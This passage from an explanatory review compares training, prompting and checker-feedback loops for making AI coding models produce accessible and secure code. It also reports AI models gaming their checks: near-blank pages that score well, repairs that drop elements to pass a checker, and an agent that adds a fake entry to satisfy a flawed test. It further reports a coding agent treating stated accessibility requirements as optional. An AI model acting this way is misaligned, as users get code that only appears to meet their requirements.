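where $r_i$ is the reward of page $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the six pages and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If three pages get 0.4 and three get 1.2, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The first three have an advantage of −1 and the others +1. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's average.

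Every token on a page gets the same advantage. If a page has excellent text alternatives but poor contrast, training makes both more likely or both less likely. The algorithm needs thousands of comparisons to separate the habits that help from those that don't. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, GRPO limits the effect of each update and penalises large departures from the model's original predictions.

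Seven serious violations, such as seven pieces of low-contrast text, reduce the reward to its minimum of zero, so a page with seven gets the same reward as a page with seventy. If all six pages score zero, the model can't learn from the differences between them. This is probably tolerable for the small pages in this experiment. But the websites in Huq and colleagues' experiment averaged more than 60 elements with poor contrast each, so this reward could rarely have distinguished a bad site from a slightly better one.

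### What A11yn improved

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 300 new requests based on real web pages. They scored each violation from 1 point for minor to 4 for critical, then divided the total by the number of elements to get an inaccessibility rate. Because of the weighting, a rate of 0.15 doesn't mean that 15% of elements had a violation.

| Model | Inaccessibility rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 0.38 |
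| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, after training with A11yn | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.29 |

The rate fell by 60%, and a small model ended up doing much better than two far more capable ones. The 14-billion-parameter version of the same model did worse than the untrained 7-billion-parameter one, which is further slight evidence against waiting for bigger models.

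A model could also earn a high reward by producing almost blank pages, which would have few violations, much as writing no code satisfied PurpCode's first reward. The published totals suggest that this didn't happen, since they work out to an average of about 47 elements per page before training and 43 after. GPT-4.1 also rated the pages' appearance, including how well the content matched the request, and the average was 3.6 out of 5 both before and after training.

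Yoon and colleagues list the types of violation that fell most, here as totals for the 300 pages:

| Violation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Content outside any landmark | 894 | 143 |
| Low text contrast | 702 | 418 |
| No single main landmark | 164 | 17 |
| Links without readable text | 129 | 47 |

Landmarks are HTML elements such as `<nav>` and `<main>` that mark the parts of a page so that screen-reader users can jump between them. Two rules about landmarks account for more than 60% of the total reduction in violations. axe-core classes both rules as best practices, so it doesn't count breaking them as failing a WCAG success criterion. The model's progress towards WCAG conformance was therefore considerably smaller than the 60% fall in violations suggests.

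Contrast errors, which do count as WCAG failures, fell by about 40%, to an average of 1.4 elements with poor contrast per page. Adding a `<main>` element is the same simple step on every page, but choosing colours is not. A model can still learn some useful habits without calculating contrast ratios. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the original model styled text as `text-gray-300`, a pale grey, and the trained model used `text-gray-800`, a dark one. Always choosing the darker style on a light background would avoid many violations.

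The test behind these results closely matches the training. Axe-core supplied the rewards and scored the final pages, and the points in the inaccessibility rate are exactly ten times the penalties in the reward. The experiment shows convincingly that reinforcement learning can reduce the violations axe-core detects. It is much weaker evidence that the pages are easier for disabled people to use, since axe-core accepts some meaningless labels and no disabled people tried the pages. Yoon and colleagues also didn't test whether buttons, menus and forms worked. They don't report how many pages had no violations, which would be the most informative figure about conformance.

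### Training on corrected pages

In *WebAccessVL*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which can take images as well as text, to repair existing pages instead of writing new ones. An annotator corrected 1,500 pages by hand, spending 7 to 10 minutes on each and trying to keep its appearance the same. The researchers used 500 for training and 1,000 for testing. For each page, the models received a screenshot, the code and a list of violations from IBM's checker.

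The test pages had an average of 5.34 violations. The best model, based on Google's Gemma 3, reduced this to 0.21, compared with 1.68 for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the examples. Gemma left 4.43 violations per page without fine-tuning and 0.44 with fine-tuning alone. Adding the list of violations and letting the model try again accounted for the rest. The 500 training examples took 7 to 10 minutes per page, or about 60 to 80 hours in total, so a small set of careful corrections can greatly reduce the violations a checker finds.

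It is less clear how well the repairs preserved the pages' design. Zheng and colleagues write that their method kept the layout of 90% of pages, but their results table gives 1.9% for the best model. The measure looks unreliable, because a model that barely edited the code scored only 2.2%. In a separate survey, 30 people compared repaired pages with the originals. Half of the time, they chose the trained model's version as the most faithful, compared with 31% for GPT-5 and 19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that the trained model preserved the design better than those two, but it doesn't show that the pages stayed the same.

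IBM's checker guided the annotator, supplied the lists of violations and counted those that remained, so this experiment has the same weakness as A11yn. A different kind of judge could help. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to find 19 kinds of design fault from a page's code and screenshots. Five come from WCAG, including some that depend on meaning, such as a form that marks an error only with a red border. The others include deceptive designs and poor layout.

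Mehta and colleagues had a larger model add faults to about 10,000 generated pages and confirm that the faults were visible, which gave them examples with known faults. They then used GRPO to train a small model, rewarding it for correct detection. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, rose from 36% to 84%. After training, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it found 76% of the faults.

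Mehta and colleagues suggest using this model to reward a page-writing model, but they haven't tried it. It could reward things that axe-core can't detect, but it would also miss about a quarter of the faults it is supposed to find, and training could push the page-writing model towards those faults. Its F1 score was only 64% for contrast between parts of the interface, such as a text box and its background, so calculating the ratio directly would be better where possible. The larger model also produced the test labels, and no human checked them. All the test pages were synthetic, so this model's accuracy on ordinary websites is unknown.

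## The case for stating the standard in the prompt

Most people who use a coding model can't retrain it, but anyone can add a sentence to its instructions. Specification prompting is possible with every model and takes effect on the next request.

Stating the standard in the prompt also makes it easy to change. To move from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2, a company can change the version number in its prompt and perhaps add a few lines about the new criteria.

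Each project can choose its own level too. Most public bodies only need AA, but a site for people with low vision might aim for AAA, which requires a text contrast of 7:1 instead of 4.5:1. Training gives a model one default, so somebody still has to tell it when a project needs a stricter level.

### Four ways to state a requirement

| Form | Example for a web page | Example for a program |
|---|---|---|
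| General reminder | All output must be accessible. | Write secure code. |
| Named standard | Conform to WCAG 2.2 at level AA. | Follow OWASP's *Secure Coding Practices*. |
| Specific rule | Group related checkboxes in a `<fieldset>` with a `<legend>`. | Pass user input to the database separately from the query. |
| Worked example | Replace `<div>Theme: ...</div>` with `<fieldset><legend>Theme</legend>...</fieldset>`. | Replace `yaml.load(f)` with `yaml.safe_load(f)`. |

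Writing a general reminder takes no expertise, but the model has to work out what "accessible" or "secure" involves. Naming a standard such as WCAG 2.2 is more definite, but the model still has to recall its 55 criteria at levels A and AA and decide which ones apply. When the prompt gives a specific rule, the person writing it has already made that decision, which requires knowing which mistakes are likely.

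A worked example shows the model correct code. Examples take up space in the prompt, so a tool may need to choose the relevant ones. SecCoder and RESCUE, two research systems for generating secure code, search a collection of secure code or security advice and add the closest matches to each prompt. For web pages, Suh (2025) tested worked examples alongside a plain instruction and self-criticism, in which the model reviews its own code.

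### Instruction files

Developers can write the standard once instead of retyping it for every request. *Embedding Accessibility into AI based software development* (Fairchild, 2026) describes custom instructions, which are text files of guidelines that a coding tool automatically adds to each prompt. One person can write the file for the whole team.

Awesome Copilot's *A11y* is a public file of this kind, based on WCAG 2.2 level AA. It lists more than 38 common mistakes, each with a severity, a way to detect it, the matching WCAG reference and corrected code.

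Fairchild advises against pasting in all of WCAG, which often makes the code worse. Putting essential rules behind a link doesn't help either, because agents won't open it. The best file is therefore a selection of rules, and whoever selects them can leave out something important.

### Asking for an accessible banking page

Guriţă and Vatavu (2025), in *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, tested two prompts on GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku. One was simply "Design the homepage of a banking app." The other asked for an accessible version and listed some requirements:

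- text that people can enlarge to 200% without losing any functions
- a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1
- a clear structure, with proper headings, landmarks and labelled form controls
- touch targets (areas to tap) of at least 44 by 44 pixels

Each model produced ten pages from each prompt, for a total of 40. Two accessibility experts rated the pages on ten success criteria, from 0 for no violation to 4 for a critical barrier. On average across the criteria, 58% of the pages from the plain prompt had a violation, compared with 19% of those from the detailed prompt. The average severity fell from 1.53 to 0.30.

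Asking for accessibility also seems to have improved features that the prompt didn't list. Experts found keyboard problems on 80% of the plain pages and none of the others, although neither prompt mentioned keyboards. Skip links, which let keyboard users jump past a menu, went from 0% to 100% of pages.

By contrast, the violation rate measured by the automatic checker MAUVE++ rose slightly, from 15.9% to 17.3%. MAUVE++ covers 50 criteria, including many that the detailed prompt didn't address. For example, no page from either prompt declared its language. Some of the disagreement may also arise because a page with little markup for assistive software has fewer attributes for a checker to flag. The experts' ten criteria included all four of the listed requirements, so their results probably overstate the improvement across WCAG as a whole.

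The pages from the detailed prompt still had some structural faults. Skip links were sometimes in the wrong place in the keyboard order, landmarks needed more descriptive labels, and some headings were at the wrong level. Guriţă and Vatavu regard fixing these as refinement, since the pages from the plain prompt often had no such structure.

Stating a number didn't guarantee the right result either. Experts found contrast and zoom violations on four of the 20 pages (20%) from the detailed prompt, a higher rate than for the plain prompt. With so few pages, the increase could easily be chance.

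The detailed prompt also mistakenly presented the 44-pixel minimum as part of level AA, when WCAG 2.1 puts it at AAA. The average target still grew from 32 to 44 pixels. This mistake improved the page, but one that understated the requirement could just as easily have made it worse.

### Showing GPT-4 its mistakes

Gustafson, in *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*, tried worked examples on a small scale. GPT-4 answered each of a set of HTML prompts ten times, and Gustafson reviewed the answers by hand. Some text fields had only a placeholder, a grey hint that disappears when the user starts typing, instead of a visible label. When a form was supposed to let people choose one or more fruits, the model often wrote something like this:

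```html
<input type="checkbox" name="fruits" value="bananas" required>
<input type="checkbox" name="fruits" value="oranges" required>
<input type="checkbox" name="fruits" value="apples" required>
```

The browser won't accept this form until the visitor ticks all three boxes, because the model used an attribute that is right for a single compulsory checkbox but doesn't work for a group.

Gustafson corrected the faulty code and saved each correction as a diff, a list of the lines removed and added, with a note explaining the problem. Adding these diffs to new prompts improved the output "dramatically". In one case, the model stopped wrapping groups of radio buttons in generic `<div>` elements and used a proper `<fieldset>` instead.

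The test has no pass rates and used an old model. In the radio-button example, the diff also corrected the same mistake that the new prompt was likely to cause. The example shows that the model could apply a correction to a similar request, but not that a few examples would help it with the rest of WCAG.

### Instruction files on current models

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Evaluation Harness and Dataset* provides much better evidence because it tested instructions on eight recent models. A page passes only if axe-core finds no failures and the page meets every requirement written for that task, such as that a dialog box must take keyboard focus when it opens.

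Each model attempted 32 tasks five times under each of three conditions. In one, the agent received no accessibility instructions. In another, it received the sentence "All output MUST be accessible." In the third, it received a file of several hundred words that named WCAG 2.2 AA and gave specific rules for forms, keyboard use, contrast and other matters. Microsoft reports these pass rates:

| Model | No instruction | One sentence | Longer file |
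|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 64% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 38% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 25% | 46% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 11% | 19% |
| All eight | 12% | 37% | 60% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt tripled the overall pass rate, and the longer file raised it fivefold. But the benefit depends heavily on the model. With the longer file, GPT-5.5 passed nearly nine times in ten, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only two times in ten.

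The instructions also helped much more with some rules than with others. Without instructions, all 160 shopping pages lacked a skip link. With the single sentence, 54 lacked one, and with the longer file, eight did. Contrast failures fell less, from 42% of all samples to 35% with the sentence and 24% with the file, even though the file gives the exact ratio. A11yn's training also improved landmarks much more than contrast.

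A few errors became more common. The share of samples that used an ARIA attribute where it isn't allowed rose from 0.2% to 1.0% with the longer file. This error is still rare, but the increase fits the earlier finding that asking for accessible code leads to more ARIA errors.

The longer file and the tests come from the same project. The file requires skip links and help text linked to its field in the code, and the tests check for both. Some of the rise from 37% to 60% may therefore come from telling the models what would be tested. That won't matter to a team that wants exactly those features, but an audit of the whole standard would give a lower figure.

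An earlier round of the project, described by Fairchild in March 2026, compared instructions of three lengths. The instruction "All output MUST be accessible" raised the average pass rate by 18 percentage points. Adding WCAG 2.2 AA by name and short rules about HTML, ARIA and keyboards brought the gain to 37 points, and detailed expert guidance brought it to 48, so the first few sentences produced most of the benefit. Results again varied widely by model. With the detailed guidance, some GPT models passed more than 90% of the time, while Grok's pass rate stayed at zero.

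The extra cost is moderate. The single sentence increased the average number of input tokens by 11%, and the longer file increased it by 50%, partly because the agents took more steps. *AI-generated accessibility, an update* recommends instruction files as the cheapest improvement a team can make, but warns that costs add up when a project has separate files for accessibility, security and other subjects. (Skills, which an agent loads only when it needs them, are one way around this.)

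### Security guidelines in Java projects

The evidence for security is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues repeated their RealSec-bench test with five security guidelines in the prompt, based on OWASP's advice and the kinds of weakness in the benchmark. One guideline tells the model to validate all input and encode all output, and another to use established cryptographic libraries. These are the results for the 105 tasks, as numbers of functions:

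| Model | Works, without guidelines | Works, with guidelines | Works and is secure, without | Works and is secure, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 17 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 68 | 65 | 27 | 30 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the guidelines helped DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 but harmed Claude, which wrote seven fewer working functions. They report that guidelines often led to code that didn't compile. The models had to put everything in one function, so adding a security check that relied on something unavailable could easily break the build. A coding agent would see the error and could fix it.

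DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 each gained three secure, working functions, and the five models combined had a net gain of three. Differences this small could be chance, so they don't support firm conclusions about any one model. The results do rule out an improvement as large as the one in Microsoft's test.

The wording of the guidelines may be partly to blame. Most of the tasks concern log injection, but the logging guideline is about keeping sensitive data out of logs, which is a different problem. The guideline about encoding output covers log injection in principle, but the model has to recognise that a log counts as output. The experiment therefore tested general principles, and a specific rule such as "remove line breaks from user input before logging it" might have worked better.

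Wang and colleagues also tried adding related code from the same project to the prompt. The best of their three search methods raised the share of functions that worked from 13% to 19%, but the joint pass rate rose only from 5.1% to 6.3%. They had picked these projects because CodeQL found many vulnerabilities in them, so some of the retrieved code may have given the models insecure examples to follow. Systems like SecCoder retrieve material chosen for its security, so this isn't a fair test of them.

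### When nobody asks for the standard

Supporters of training object to specification prompting because many users don't know what to ask for. These users are also the least likely to notice that something is missing from the result.

Someone other than the user can state the standard, though. A company can put an instruction file in every project, and a beginner can copy a public one. Gustafson recommends that toolmakers include detailed accessibility guidance in their default instructions, which would reach users who know nothing about accessibility. Microsoft's results suggest that even one sentence from a toolmaker could make a large difference.

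This answers the objection only if toolmakers act on it. All 90 websites in Huq and colleagues' experiment had violations, so whatever default instructions Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode gave their models in mid-2026 were not enough. Default guidance also uses tokens on requests that have nothing to do with web pages, unless the tool can tell when the guidance is relevant.

### When the model treats a rule as optional

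Writing a rule down doesn't mean the model will follow it. In *LLM biased against accessible code (Claude Code issue #56079)*, Gustafson relays a complaint from a Claude Code user whose project had a requirements file specifying "WCAG 2.2 AA minimum". The agent reportedly treated accessibility fixes as optional anyway. When the user asked why, the model described the fixes as "optional trade-offs rather than requirements" and called this a problem of values, not missing knowledge.

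This is one user's account of one project, with no count of how often the behaviour occurred. The model's explanation adds little, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour without reliable access to the cause. Gustafson calls the behaviour a conscious choice, but this evidence can't establish that.

Microsoft's results show that most of the models it tested don't simply ignore such instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks most like an exception, because the one-sentence instruction raised its passes only from 10 to 14 out of 160, which could be chance. But a low pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model ignored the rule or tried to follow it and failed.

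Clearer wording may help. Fairchild recommends writing rules with "MUST" and "MUST NOT" and putting them in lists. Some instruction files instead make fixes sound optional. Awesome Copilot's file, for example, labels certain fixes as suggestions to plan for a later version. That is a sensible way for a busy team to set priorities, but it also permits an agent to leave those fixes out.

Even the firmest wording only makes compliance more likely. Fairchild also recommends automatic accessibility checks that block a change until it passes, so that a violation can't get through just because the agent gave the rule low priority.

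## The case for checking the output with tools

A checker can find violations that training and prompting failed to prevent, because it applies a rule the same way every time, whatever the model has learned. A model that has seen millions of pale grey captions may keep choosing that color, but axe-core calculates the contrast of each caption and reports those below 4.5:1.

With tool feedback, the model receives these findings and repairs its own code. Like prompting, this works with any model, and a toolmaker can build it in. The findings can include facts that a model can't easily work out while writing, such as which background colour is behind a caption or which input crashes the program.

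Coding agents already test their work, so adding an accessibility checker to their tests looks like a small change. The agents that built the 90 websites for Huq and colleagues spent nearly half of their actions on verification, but none on accessibility.

### One loop, step by step

Suppose an agent is building the recipe form of a meal planner and writes this:

```html
Servings <input type="number" name="servings">
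```

The word "Servings" appears next to the box and the form works, so ordinary tests pass. A feedback loop then runs a checker on the page. One rule in IBM's checker is that every form control must have an associated label, and this box has none. The program running the loop sends the model the rule, the faulty line and usually a severity. The model repairs the line:

```html
<label for="servings">Servings</label>
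<input type="number" id="servings" name="servings">
```

The checker then runs again, because a repair that looks right in isolation can conflict with the rest of the page. For example, the shopping list may already have a field with the id `servings`, so the new label attaches to that field instead. IBM's checker also requires a label to refer to a unique id, so the model gets a new finding and changes the id to `recipe-servings` in both places. The third run reports no problems, and the loop stops. Most loops also stop after a fixed number of rounds, in case the model never fixes the problem.

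### A loop with a second model as the checker

*Human or LLM?* (Suh and Malek, 2025) compared a feedback loop with several kinds of prompt. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B regenerated the interface files of ten real web projects. One instance of the model summarised each block of the original code, and another wrote a new version from the summary, so the second couldn't simply copy the original.

They tried five ways of writing the code. The plain prompt didn't mention accessibility, and a second told the model to follow accessibility guidelines. A third added a correct and a faulty example for each type of violation found earlier (34 types for IBM's checker). In the self-criticism condition, the model reviewed its own code once and revised it.

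The fifth method, FeedA11y, revises code in a loop. The model writes a first draft from the plain prompt. A second model receives the code, the style of each element and a checker's rules, and reports the violations. The first model then fixes only the reported violations. The loop repeats until the code stops changing or three rounds have passed.

These are the average shares of elements with a violation, among the elements that could have one:

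| How the code was written | GPT-4o, IBM's checker | Qwen, IBM's checker | GPT-4o, QualWeb | Qwen, QualWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 42.5% | 42.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Plain prompt | 34.7% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| Instruction | 38.6% | 37.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| Examples | 44.9% | 44.4% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Self-criticism | 38.1% | 42.3% | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| FeedA11y | 29.2% | 30.0% | 11.2% | 10.7% |

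Asking for accessibility mostly made the code worse, whereas Microsoft found the opposite with newer models. Suh and Malek noticed that the extra ARIA attributes sometimes conflicted with the rest of the project, which the models couldn't see because they were writing one block at a time. This problem is smaller when models write whole new pages, as Microsoft's did.

FeedA11y did best on IBM's checker with both models. With GPT-4o on QualWeb, it did slightly worse than the plain prompt, although the paper concludes that it consistently outperforms every prompting technique. About two thirds of GPT-4o's average improvement over the plain prompt on IBM's checker came from one project, Django's website, where the rate fell from 77% to 40%.

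The second model in the loop looked for violations by reading the checker's rules, without running the checker. It could therefore miss violations or report false ones, and a loop with a real checker might do better. The scoring was stricter than in many such experiments, because IBM's checker did the scoring when the feedback was based on QualWeb's rules, and vice versa.

Suh and Malek also removed parts of the second model's input to see which mattered. Leaving out the element styles raised the violation rate by 15%, while leaving out the descriptions of the guidelines raised it by only 1%. This makes sense if the model has already learned the contrast rule but can't apply it without the colours.

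Each checker gives the same verdict on the same page every time, but the results also show that verdicts differ between checkers. IBM's checker flagged 42.5% of the relevant elements in the human-written code and QualWeb flagged 12.5%, so the choice of checker decides which version of the standard the model has to meet.

### Repairing known violations

*AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) describes a system that uses an accessibility checker to guide repairs to existing pages. The system runs axe-core and scores each violation from 1 to 5 for severity. A model then receives the faulty snippet, the relevant guideline and, for contrast violations, the colours that the browser displays. The system checks the model's correction and, if violations remain, gives the model one more attempt with feedback on what is still wrong. It keeps whichever version has the lowest score, including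 the original, so a repair can't make things worse by that measure.

They tested it on 250 violations from real websites. The second attempt made a large difference to the number fixed:

| Model | Fixed after one attempt | Fixed after two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 184 | 204 |
| Mistral-7B | 162 | 200 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 153 | 183 |

The best of three earlier prompting methods fixed 141 with GPT-4. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, nearly matched GPT-4 once it had feedback. This is good evidence for the main argument for tools, which is that checking the output makes the result depend less on what the model learned.

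The study by Fathallah and colleagues is weaker evidence about finished websites. Its system corrects one snippet at a time, and they haven't yet built the step that puts the snippets back into a page, where two corrections may conflict. They also didn't test whether the pages still worked. They used axe-core both to guide the repairs and to count the successes. Low contrast was among the violations that most often remained after the repairs.

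### Feedback for developers

Many people write code with an assistant, and they also have to act on what the checking tools find. For *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) watched 16 developers use GitHub Copilot. None of them asked it for accessible code, not even the two who knew about WCAG.

CodeA11y is an extension for Copilot with three parts. The first writes code and is always instructed to meet WCAG 2.1 level AA. The second reads an axe checker's error log and suggests repairs related to the current conversation. The third reminds the developer to complete manual steps, such as replacing a placeholder with a real description.

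Twenty other developers, mostly new to accessibility, worked on the code of two real websites. Each used ordinary Copilot on one site and CodeA11y on the other, without learning that the study was about accessibility. The researchers graded the results from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (good):

| Task | Copilot | CodeA11y |
|---|---|---|
| Add a form with labels | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Make a button visible | 0.7 | 1.3 |
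| Describe an image | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Add links with clear text | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Mowar and colleagues report the first three differences as significant, but with ten people per tool on each task, only the difference for forms would be significant in the usual two-sided test. The study also can't show how much the checker contributed, because all three parts of CodeA11y were active at once. It suggests that developers will accept the help, because they rated the two assistants about equally easy to use, and only four mentioned accessibility when the researchers asked about new coding practices.

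### Giving coding agents an accessibility Skill

Huq and colleagues tested the idea on current agents that build whole websites. From 3,658 accessibility Skills on GitHub, they chose two of the 50 that appeared in the most repositories. One, a general audit Skill, covers many success criteria, with code samples and links to tools and documentation. The other, a contrast Skill, covers one criterion and includes three scripts for checking it. They edited the descriptions so that agents would load the Skills after building a site, without the user having to ask.

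They picked 24 of the original sites, eight per project, with equal numbers from each quarter of the accessibility scores. Agents then built each site again under the same conditions, once with each Skill:

| Average for the 24 sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with low contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
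| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |
| Runs that checked accessibility | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Tokens used | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

Both Skills raised the accessibility score significantly, but every site still had violations. With the general Skill, all eight travel journals and seven of the eight meal planners improved. Four course catalogues improved and four got worse, often with the same contrast and naming errors as before.

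The contrast Skill wasn't significantly better than the general one, even on contrast. Fewer than half of the agents with the audit Skill ran any accessibility check. Reading the Skill seems to have helped by itself, as the agents mentioned accessibility about ten times per run in their visible reasoning, compared with once without a Skill. Some of the improvement therefore came from specification prompting rather than tool feedback.

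The general Skill also introduced new errors. Agents added longer `aria-label` descriptions that left out the visible text of a control, the same mistake as in the "EpochHistory" button. The three blind testers compared one pair of sites per project, built without a Skill and with the general one. These are the numbers of problems they reported:

| Project | Tester 1 | Tester 2 | Tester 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
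| Course catalogue | 4 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Meal planner | 10 → 9 | 7 → 5 | 5 → 6 |
| Travel journal | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |

The total fell from 38 to 32. This was a modest improvement for the people the standard is meant to help, but the meal planner remained hard to use.

The most worrying result is the 19-point fall in functional correctness with the general Skill. The meal planners fell the most, from passing 93% of tests to 62.5%. Chance probably doesn't explain a fall this large, although repeated runs of the same configuration differed by about seven points.

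Huq and colleagues don't trace the failures to particular changes. One plausible cause is that the general Skill leads agents to rework forms and menus after testing them. The contrast Skill mostly changes colours, which rarely stops a form from working, and the three-point fall with it was small and inconsistent. The meal planner has the most controls to break, which is also consistent with this explanation.

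### Repairs that satisfy the checker and break the program

A repair that simply removes the faulty part will pass a checker that only detects violations. Fathallah and colleagues saw models drop elements this way with the earlier prompting methods they tested. A model given a snippet with sixteen elements to correct might return only nine.

Similar things happen in secure coding. Patir and colleagues tested a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own code without running any tests. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 71% to 96%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 85% to 60%. As a result, the share of all programs that both worked and were secure fell slightly. In one task, the model switched to a stronger encryption mode, so the decryption code the task specified could no longer read the result.

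The obvious response is to run functional tests in the same loop and reject any repair that fails them. How well this works depends on where the tests come from, and a user who asks for a program in one sentence rarely supplies any.

### Static analysis, fuzzing and self-written tests

AutoSafeCoder uses three agents. One writes the program. Another, also a language model, checks the code for weaknesses without running it (static analysis). The third uses fuzzing. It takes a valid input, changes it in many ways, such as making it much longer, and runs the program on each version to see whether it crashes. The coding agent then fixes the problems the other two find.

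Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors, because a name that is too long for its block of memory often causes a crash. It is less useful for log injection. A program that writes a false line into a log keeps running normally, so only the static analysis could catch it.

SCGAgent gives the coding agent secure-coding guidelines and has it write its own unit tests (small tests of individual functions). According to Patir and colleagues, this lets a model that doesn't reason before answering perform comparably to models that do. But a model that overlooks line breaks when writing code may also overlook them when writing tests. It could also weaken a test that its code fails.

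SecGent, which Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, introduced in October 2026, deals with both problems. Take a task that asks for a function to format a message as a log entry, with no mention of security:

1. A model imagines an insecure solution. The system uses this to search 944 CWE entries and keeps the five most relevant, including log injection.
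2. A testing agent sees the task and the five entries, but no code. It writes a functional test, which checks that "Hello, World!" comes out in the right format, and a security test, which checks that line breaks and tabs in a message don't reach the log.
3. The system freezes both tests, so nobody can change them later.
4. A coding agent writes the function from the task and the five entries, without seeing the tests.
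5. Both tests run. In this example the function formats the greeting correctly but lets the line break through.
6. The coding agent receives the failure message and proposes a repair, such as replacing line breaks with spaces.

Let $f$ be 1 if a program passes the functional test and 0 if it fails, and let $s$ be the same for the security test. A repair $y'$ replaces the current program $y$ only if

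$$f(y') \ge f(y), \qquad s(y') \ge s(y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(y') + s(y') > f(y) + s(y)$$

The log function starts with $f = 1$ and $s = 0$. A repair replaces it if it scores $f = 1$ and $s = 1$. A repair that blocks the attack but ruins the format would score $f = 0$ and $s = 1$, which fails the first condition, so the system keeps the old version. Each program gets at most two repair attempts.

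CWEval's own tests, which played no part in the loop, gave these joint pass rates for three of the five models:

| Model | Plain prompt | SecGent without repairs | SecGent with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.9% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.6% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 89.4% | 92.1% |

At least three quarters of each model's improvement came before any repair, when the coding agent had only received the CWE entries and SecGent's instructions. SecGent is therefore mainly a good way of choosing what to put in the prompt. Its search ranked the right weakness in the top five for 89% of tasks, compared with 47% for a search using the task description alone.

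General-purpose agents can also run tests, but they may not test the right thing. On 48 of the tasks, Claude Code with the same Sonnet model had a joint pass rate of 86.7% when prompted to check that its code worked, and 87.9% when prompted to write secure code as well. SecGent reached 93.3%. The gap is modest, and Patir and colleagues found a much larger gain for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini just from having files and a shell.

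Across all five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs. Of these, 71 turned a failing program into one that passed both the functional and security tests in CWEval, and 66 of those 71 programs had previously failed the functional tests. In one case, a program was supposed to allow redirects only to example.com and its subdomains, but Gemma's first version rejected music.example.com. The functional test exposed this error, and the security test confirmed that the repaired version still rejected example.com.attacker.com.

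Eleven repairs broke programs that had been both working and secure, mostly because the frozen tests were wrong. One task was to return the output of a command that lists a folder's contents. The testing agent wrongly expected the folder's own name to appear in the list, so the coding agent changed a correct program to add a fake entry. The change passed the test and met the acceptance rule. Al Mamun and Uddin conclude that generated tests also need to be validated.

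### What the checks cost

The general Skill increased token use by 53% and the contrast Skill by 41%, about 1.5 and 1.2 million extra tokens per website, respectively. Repeated runs of the same configuration without a Skill already differed by 1.8 million tokens on average, so the increase is within the variation that users of these agents already see. Huq and colleagues didn't report how long the agents took, but the number of actions per run rose by about a fifth with the general Skill, which gives a rough idea of the delay.

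SecGent needs more calls relative to the size of the task. For a single function, it may call a model nine times instead of once: four times to find the weaknesses, twice to write the tests, once to write the code and twice to repair it. The number is often lower, and it falls as models improve, because a program that passes both tests needs no repair. Only 73 of Sonnet 5.5's 595 programs went through the repair stage, compared with 385 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

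Running a conventional checker such as axe-core uses no tokens, but the model uses them to read the findings and rewrite the code. Correcting pages by hand, as WebAccessVL's annotator did, also takes time.

### Rules that no tool can check

The label in the recipe form would also have passed if it had said "Number" or "Field 3". A loop repeats only until the checker finds no errors, so it doesn't train the model to meet requirements the checker can't test. A checker also accepts an empty text alternative, because in HTML `alt=""` means that an image is decorative and a screen reader can skip it. Mowar and colleagues saw developers paste Copilot's empty `alt` attributes into their code, next to a note to fill in a description.

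A language model can check some of these requirements. AccessGuru gives GPT-4o a page's code and a screenshot and prompts it to find faults of meaning, such as an image whose description is just "image". On 16 pages, GPT-4o reported 104 such faults, none of which axe-core would have flagged. In a separate test, two experienced web developers judged that GPT-4 had properly corrected 53 of 55 faults of this kind.

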